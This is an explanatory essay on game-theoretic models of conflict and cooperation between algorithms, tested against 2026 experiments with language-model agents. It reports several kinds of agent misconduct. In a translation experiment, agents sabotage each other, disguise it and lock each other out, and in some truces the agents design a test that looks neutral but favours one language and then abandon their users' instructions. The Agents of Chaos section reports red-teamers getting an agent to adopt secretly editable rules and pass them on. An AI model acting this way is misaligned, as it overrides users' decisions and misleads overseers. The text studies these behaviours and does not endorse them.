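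A strong B expects 80 − 10 = 70 from fighting, so it will let A have at most 30. A weak B expects only 10, so it will let A have up to 90. If A demands 30, it always gets 30. If A demands 90, it gets 90 half the time and otherwise fights a strong B, which is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to A. That averages 50, so A should demand 90, even though this leads to a fight half the time.

B can't prevent the fight just by saying it is strong, because a weak B would say the same. B needs a way to prove its strength, but the proof might reveal something that A could use against it. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies agents that can reveal information only if the other side commits to a particular agreement. Clifton also suggests that AI systems could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what is needed to reach a bargain.

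#### Promises that cannot be made binding

Two parties may want to make peace but be unable to trust each other's promises. In one of Clifton's examples, two countries claim a holy site that they cannot divide. A lottery would be better than a war, but the loser could still go to war. A country may also attack a rival that is growing stronger, because the rival cannot guarantee that it will remain peaceful.

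In one of the remedies Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss, each side gives up its most harmful options in small steps and checks that the other has done the same before continuing. This does not always work, because one side may gain by stopping partway.

A program that can read another program's code can also cooperate with probability 1% and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its choice. If two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually ends when one of them cooperates without simulating. Each program in the chain copies that choice, so both cooperate. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, a program that always defects against this one would get 5 in 1% of meetings and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.04 instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

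#### Rival ideas of a fair split

The ability to make firm commitments can also make conflict more likely. Suppose two systems would gain a total of 10 by working together, and each commits in advance to accept no less than 6. Each may have expected the other to settle for 4, but now neither can back down, so they lose the whole gain. The same ability makes threats more credible, which may encourage parties to threaten each other more often.

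Clifton suggests that parties could commit to a fallback procedure in case their first demands are incompatible. Torges points out, however, that they may disagree about the procedure too. One side may also not mind fighting. For example, training that rewards an agent for beating its opponents could teach it to accept a loss if its opponents lose more.

Clifton sees some reason for optimism, because advanced AI systems may be much better than people at proving what they know and making binding commitments. But they might develop the ability to start a destructive conflict before they develop these skills.

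### What the models leave out

Game theory usually assumes that players know they are in a game. Britain's car chargers have no information about other chargers, so they can't negotiate, make promises or prove anything to each other. Their designers can still use a model to predict the surge in demand and prevent it.

Some algorithms also have no objective. The two programs that raised the book's price to $23 million never compared prices to see which would earn more, so they are better described as a feedback loop than as two sellers trying to make a profit.

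Learning algorithms may have an objective but never reach an equilibrium. The price of anarchy is then a poor guide to the harm they will do. For example, Ezaki and colleagues' agents lost a lot of time by switching roads every day, even though their game's price of anarchy is 1. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) also reports cycles among Q-learning programs in a Braess network. To predict what such algorithms will do, developers need to test them in groups, with the messages and mix of models they are likely to meet.

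The table matches the main kinds of failure to a model and a possible remedy.

| Failure | Model | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars follow different rules | Coordination game | A shared convention |
| Neither side wants to give way | Chicken | A signal that tells them who goes first |
| Each side gains by harming the other | Prisoner's dilemma | Repeated meetings or an enforceable agreement |
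| Both want to cooperate but lack trust | Stag hunt | A commitment that the other side can check |
| Too many users crowd a road or server | Congestion game | Tolls, limits or assigned routes |
| Learning agents fight over scarce resources | Sequential social dilemma | More resources, or training that accounts for the other's learning |
| One side misjudges the other's strength | Bargaining with private information | Proof of strength, with limits on how the other can use it |
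| Both sides commit to demanding too much | Bargaining with commitments | A fallback procedure agreed in advance |
| Fixed rules amplify each other | Feedback loop | A price ceiling or automatic cut-off |
| Algorithms unaware of each other act at once | Simulation of the whole group | Random delays |
| Learning agents never settle | Simulation of the agents as they learn | Group tests before release, and less uniform information |

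## Whether language-model agents cooperate only after they stop colliding

Game theory can predict how a group of algorithms will eventually behave, but Chiodo and Müller's claim is partly about the order of events. On one reading, algorithms cannot begin to cooperate until they have stopped harming each other. Experiments with language-model agents are well suited to looking for that order, because researchers can record every message the agents send and every change they make. In 2026, several teams had these agents work on shared code, talk to each other for days or plan routes for simulated robots.

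### Eighty agents build a game

Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game for a web browser. Each group had 12 hours and shared a forum and a code repository, and each agent had its own virtual computer. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its edits into the main version. Anthropic tested five Claude models from the Sonnet, Opus and Mythos lines.

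Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents had merged by the end. It also measured code sharing, the extent to which an agent worked on files that others had helped to write. Suppose an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest. The score weights the other agents' share of each file by the agent's own share, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that worked only on files it wrote alone would score 0.

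| Model | Worked on the same files | Merged most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Yes | No |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Hardly | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | Yes | Yes |

In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents 980, but they merged few of them. Their edits often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share they merged fell steeply as the groups grew. Chiodo and Müller's arithmetic may explain the decline, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents, from 45 pairs among 10 agents to 3,160 among 80.

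The table's three outcomes, in which agents clash, keep apart or work together, resemble the conflicted, de-conflicted and coordinated coalitions in NATO SAS-065's scheme. The two model lines with an older and a newer member did not both move through these outcomes in order. Opus went from clashing to keeping apart, while Sonnet went from clashing to successful sharing, with no version in between that kept apart. Anthropic compared finished models rather than following one through training, so Sonnet 5 may still have gone through a stage of keeping apart as it learned.

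Avoidance may also replace cooperation. An agent that edits only its own files gets its changes merged, so it has little reason to risk working on another agent's. It is like the hare hunters in the stag hunt, who don't harm each other but also never cooperate to catch a stag.

Anthropic's measure of success also favours the view that agents cooperate only after they stop colliding. A group counts as coordinating well only if it merges most of its changes, so a group whose edits often clashed could not appear to share code successfully. None of the groups made a good game. The games ran too fast for people to play and had baffling interfaces. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

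#### Colliding by being alike

In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Having the same goal did not prevent these collisions, because they came from agents making the same reasonable choice. This tendency to choose alike also contributed to the flood of 2.4 million requests in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

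Such choices can be surprisingly specific. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several in separate runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic expects agents with different histories and from different developers to vary more.

Agents can collide in this way before they have had any chance to cooperate. Adding a random number to each branch name would be enough to prevent these collisions and, like the random delay in Britain's car chargers, would not require any agent to know about the others. That supports the advice to deal with collisions early, but adding a random number does not teach an agent to work with others.

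#### When there is little to collide over

Avoidance mattered less in another of Anthropic's experiments, where the agents did not depend on each other's work. A group of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings, built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents that each worked alone on an assigned part of the code found 21.

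The comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the group used about four times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and roughly half of its finds were outside the code that the separate agents had to search. Within that code, the group and the separate agents found about as many flaws per token. Still, the agents in the group divided up the work and checked each other's results without first having to overcome a history of collisions. An agent that missed a flaw did not undo anyone else's work.

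### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Opus 4.6, which merged so few changes in the game experiment, did much better in a project from February 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents based on that model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of almost $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux operating-system kernel for three types of processor.

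The agents had no forum or manager. Before starting a task, an agent claimed it by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, which tracks changes to code, forced the second to choose another. This rule works like one of Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws because Carlini set it in advance and every agent followed it.

The rule kept agents off each other's tasks, but Carlini reports that their code edits still conflicted frequently and that the agents resolved the conflicts themselves. They worked together productively for two weeks while still colliding, which counts against the idea that cooperation cannot begin until collisions stop. The harm was mild, however, because a conflicting edit usually does no damage beyond the time needed to fix it. Carlini reports no comparison with a single agent on the same budget, so it is unclear how much the agents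 gained from working together.

The attempt to compile Linux fits Chiodo and Müller's order better than the rest of the project does. Early on, the agents had hundreds of separate tests to pass, and each could pick a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents got no further than one would have.

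Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test program used GCC to compile most of Linux and left a random selection of files to the agents' compiler. If Linux then worked, the bug had to be in some other file. If it did not, the agent could hand more files to GCC until it found the one at fault. Because different agents tested different files, they found different bugs and could make progress at the same time. (They later had to look for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.)

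In this case, the collisions did have to stop before the agents could make further progress. But Carlini stopped them by dividing up the task, and the agents did not have to learn anything about each other.

Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Claiming tasks does not prevent this, because two different tasks can depend on the same code. Carlini responded by requiring every change to pass automatic tests before it was merged into the main version.

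The compiler project and the game experiment used the same model, but the compiler team was smaller than most of the game groups, had a rule for claiming tasks, and could test whether its program worked. A game has no comparable test of whether it is fun. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, but the contrast suggests that how often agents collide depends on their surroundings as well as their abilities.

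### Code that merges and still fails

If collisions were the main obstacle to cooperation, agents that collided less should succeed more often. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with *CooperBench*, a set of 652 programming tasks in which two agents add different features to the same program. The agents work on separate copies but can message each other.

Messages between agents significantly reduced conflicting edits for four of the five models, but did not significantly improve any model's success rate. Agents that began by sending a plan had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Agreeing on who will edit which lines is easier than agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but never discussed what values their code should use, and the combined program failed.

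Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both now more than a year old, completed about 25% of the tasks. A single agent given both features succeeded about twice as often. In a smaller test with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave two agents separate requests from people who might not know about each other. Some requests required changes to the same code. For example, one person might want a list sorted without regard to capital letters, while another wants it in descending order. One line of code can do both, but if each agent rewrites the line only for its own request, their changes will clash. Other requests were complementary, meaning the two new pieces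 of code had to fit together.

The table gives the share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| Arrangement | Requests that clash | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| Two at once, able to send messages | 20% | 63% |
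| Two at once, with messages and each other's request | 56% | 83% |

Telling the agents about each other made no significant difference, and letting them send messages helped only a little. The best of four ways of exchanging messages reached 32% and 77%. These results fit poorly with Chiodo and Müller's emphasis on recognition and communication. The agents did better when they knew exactly what the other agent had to do or could see its finished code.

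Taking turns would be slow for a large group, and it did not prevent all harm. When the requests clashed, the second agent overwrote the first one's work in 23% of cases. Showing agents a history of earlier edits made overwriting more common, apparently because the agents often treated those edits as failed attempts at the task they had been given.

Mediratta and colleagues also examined why pairs of Opus 4.8 agents failed when they worked at the same time. When the requests clashed, 58% of failures involved two pieces of code that each passed their own tests but could not be combined. Nearly all of these produced conflicting edits, so collisions were an obstacle. When the requests were complementary, 53% of failures involved code that merged without conflict but did not work, because the agents had chosen different names or data formats. Preventing conflicting edits would not have helped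 these pairs.

Some pairs of agents agreed on a correct design but still failed. Sometimes each agent left the merging to the other. Sometimes both avoided the disputed code even though the task required changing it, and this avoidance prevented cooperation.

It is unclear how often clean merges hide a failure in practice. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) changed functions in Django, a widely used web framework, while an agent wrote code that relied on the old versions. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs, and a message describing the finished change prevented the failure in 82% of runs. But when they gave agents 417 pairs of tasks from Django's history, only one of 834 runs had such a failure. Neither failure rate is a good estimate for agents whose work nobody has reviewed, because the first experiment created conflicts deliberately and the second used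 tasks whose original changes had been reviewed by people, who may have chosen or adjusted them to be compatible.

Agents can also fail to cooperate when they have nothing to collide over. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent knew something the others did not. Groups based on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups based on other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The groups failed because agents kept useful facts to themselves or gave way too easily once the others seemed to agree.

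These tests are good evidence that avoiding collisions is not enough for cooperation, though Chiodo and Müller never claimed it was. The tests are weaker evidence on whether agents must stop colliding before they can cooperate, because most record only whether a group succeeded in the end.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In one experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model conflicting tasks. Each had to translate the same shared program from Python into a different language, and none of them knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours, after seeing similar conflicts in real use.

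The agents first collided by undoing each other's work without meaning to harm each other. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and models of every generation turned to deliberate sabotage, which no longer counts as a collision. They disrupted each other's work, protected their own and sometimes disguised what they were doing.

An episode could end by force (one agent shut the others out), by passivity (all but one gave up) or in a truce (all three agreed on a way to stop), or it could remain unsettled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

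In many of the truces, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to decide. In these episodes, agreement helped end the harm, the reverse of the order Chiodo and Müller propose.

In some other episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the fight by locking the others out, then restored their access, and all three made a truce. The fighting stopped before the cooperation began, which is consistent with the claim, but the harm continued because the locked-out agents could no longer do their jobs. The agent that locked them out had also won without learning to avoid harm. Anthropic reports when episodes were settled, but not when the agents first made a constructive offer, so we cannot tell from its figures how often cooperation began during the fighting.

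The 98% figure also doesn't measure how much damage the agents did before they reached a truce. Anthropic notes that Mythos models were often able to lock out other agents before resolving the conflict productively. A more capable model may resolve conflicts better but also do harm faster.

#### Whether the truces helped the users

A truce between agents may not be good for the people they work for. Three users had each asked for a different language, and the shared program could not end up in all three. Asking a person to decide takes time but keeps the choice with people.

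In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents chose the programming language themselves by testing which one made the program run fastest. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for speed, considered which tests would look neutral while favouring Rust. Rust won, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

Whether this was cooperation depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the alternative was four hours of sabotage and a broken program, even the losing users may have been better off. But if the users would otherwise have been asked, the contest took away their say in the decision, and two of the three did not get the language they wanted. The contest resembles the coin toss at the one-lane bridge, which prevents crashes but gives the cars a slightly worse result on average than random choices would.

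Anderson worries that more aggressive training could make agents push so hard to finish their tasks that small mistakes set off surprising conflicts, even among agents that developers expect to cooperate. The experiment gives some support to this, since a fight started just because three people asked for different languages. However, it used copies of one model at a time. Copies may understand each other unusually easily, and agents from rival developers might find it harder to agree on a truce.

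### A conversation that lasted nine days

In most of these experiments, agents had a few hours and a well-defined task. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran continuously for two weeks, with their own email accounts and access to chat servers. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers tried to make them misbehave.

A person was prompting two agents every few messages, and a worried owner shut one of them down because they seemed to be stuck in an endless conversation. The researchers then tried to create a real loop. Someone told two agents they didn't own, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

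This was a feedback loop but not quite a collision, because the person who started it wanted to waste the owners' resources. The waste was also small. The agents that wrote the compiler generated 140 million tokens in two weeks, more than 2,000 times as many as the loop did.

The exchange opened with a question about how agents could coordinate, and Ash and Flux then designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as reusable instructions. They were therefore working together in the same conversation that was wasting their owners' resources. But nobody had asked for the protocol, and Shapira and colleagues do not report that it helped anyone. Cooperation requires a benefit to every party, so this may have been only joint work.

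In an earlier attempt to create a loop, Flux mistook its own messages for those of another copy of itself. It began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with this supposed twin. Ash worked out what was happening but did nothing about it, and Flux ended the conversation after about six minutes.

Other agents cooperated without any sign that they had harmed each other first. Researchers asked an agent called Doug to teach another, Mira, to download research papers. When Doug's instructions failed on Mira's computer, the two worked out how their systems differed and found a method that worked. Later, after Mira had agreed to a researcher's request to move a file, Doug warned her that the request looked like an attempt at manipulation. The two agreed on a more cautious policy, although nobody had told them to discuss one.

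These agents could cooperate without first learning to avoid each other during the study. But they may have learned this in training, since the human writing used to train models includes many examples of people avoiding conflict. Most studies of language-model agents can show the order in which behaviours appear in an experiment, but not the order in which the model acquired the abilities behind those behaviours.

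Sharing information also spread problems. After a researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules that the researcher could secretly edit, Ash passed the rules on to another agent without being asked. Shapira and colleagues present all these episodes as case studies, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

### Robots that collide on the way to a good plan

The clearest evidence about whether collisions must stop before cooperation begins comes from a study in which collisions rose before they fell. In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) had three agents plan routes for nine robots on a grid with walls. Each agent was based on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and controlled three of the robots. In every round, each agent proposed new routes for its own robots while the current plan stayed fixed. A coordinator then calculated an exact score for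 the proposals and decided which to accept.

Each plan gets a score, and lower is better. A robot that reaches its goal adds its travel time to the score, a robot that never arrives adds 148 plus its remaining distance, and each collision adds 100. Suppose a robot's shortest route takes 16 steps. The robot adds 148 + 16 = 164 if it stays where it is and 16 if it takes that route, so getting it to its goal lowers the score by 148.

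The starting plan has no collisions because all nine robots stand still. Suppose two agents each propose a route that delivers one robot, but the routes collide once. Accepting one proposal saves 148, while accepting both saves 2 × 148 − 100 = 196, so it is better to accept the collision for now and fix it later.

When the coordinator could accept any combination of proposals, it accepted a conflicting pair in more than half of the first rounds. The average number of collisions rose from zero to 2.3 on one map and 3.3 on another, then returned to zero by the end. A rule against collisions at every step would have forced the coordinator to reject many useful routes.

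Ilin and Richtárik compared several ways of combining the agents' work. In the table, excess cost is the average difference in cost between the final plan and the best possible one, and a safe plan delivers every robot without a collision.

| Method | Safe final plans | Excess cost on each map | Search time on each map |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent plans for all nine robots | 39 of 40 | 12.0 and 19.5 | 613 and 538 seconds |
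| Accept one agent's proposal per round | 40 of 40 | 5.9 and 7.2 | 481 and 482 seconds |
| Accept the best combination | 40 of 40 | 5.4 and 12.8 | 340 and 310 seconds |
| Accept every proposal unchecked | 39 of 40 | 5.0 and 10.1 | 601 and 424 seconds |
| Accept one proposal, with agents told nothing about the others' robots | 2 of 20 | 313.1 and 181.4 | 326 and 178 seconds |

Accepting the best combination of proposals cut the search time by about 30% compared with accepting one proposal per round, and the final plans were about as good. Accepting every proposal was not significantly faster, because the plan often got worse and needed repair. So tolerating collisions helped only when the coordinator had checked that the benefits outweighed the harm.

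The last row shows purely local optimisation. On the first map, the agents delivered all nine robots in every run, but each plan still contained between one and five collisions. In most of these runs, the agents had found the shortest routes for their own robots, so they left them unchanged. In the other team methods, the coordinator told agents about each collision it found and showed them the other robot's route. In one run, an agent with this information moved its robot to a different route of the same length. This removed the last collision and cut the cost from 244 to 144, the lowest possible, and the other agent didn't have to change anything.

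Ilin and Richtárik also proved that, under certain assumptions, the expected excess cost falls by at least a fixed share each round, until it reaches a floor set by errors in what the agents know about each other. That share is

α = μq/κ.

Here μ measures how much the agents could improve the plan by changing their own parts one at a time, relative to the remaining excess cost. q is the fraction of that improvement they find, and κ measures how much their proposals interfere. On the first map, μ was at least 0.43 and q averaged 0.66. κ is 3 in the worst case, which gives a reduction of about 9% per round. When the coordinator accepted the best combination, κ averaged about 1.2, which would give about 24%. The total cost must fall for the proof to hold, but the number of collisions can rise along the way.

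This is an unusual counterexample to the idea that algorithms must stop colliding before they can cooperate. The collisions existed only in plans, and with real robots the agents would have to remove every collision before the robots moved. The agents also worked towards one shared score that a coordinator could measure exactly, an arrangement that companies with competing algorithms rarely have.

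Agents could still improve a plan without collisions by cooperating. In six of the runs in which the coordinator accepted one agent's proposal per round, the final plan was within 3 points of the best possible cost, but no agent could improve it alone. Two agents would have had to change their routes together, and each looked for improvements assuming the other would keep its route.
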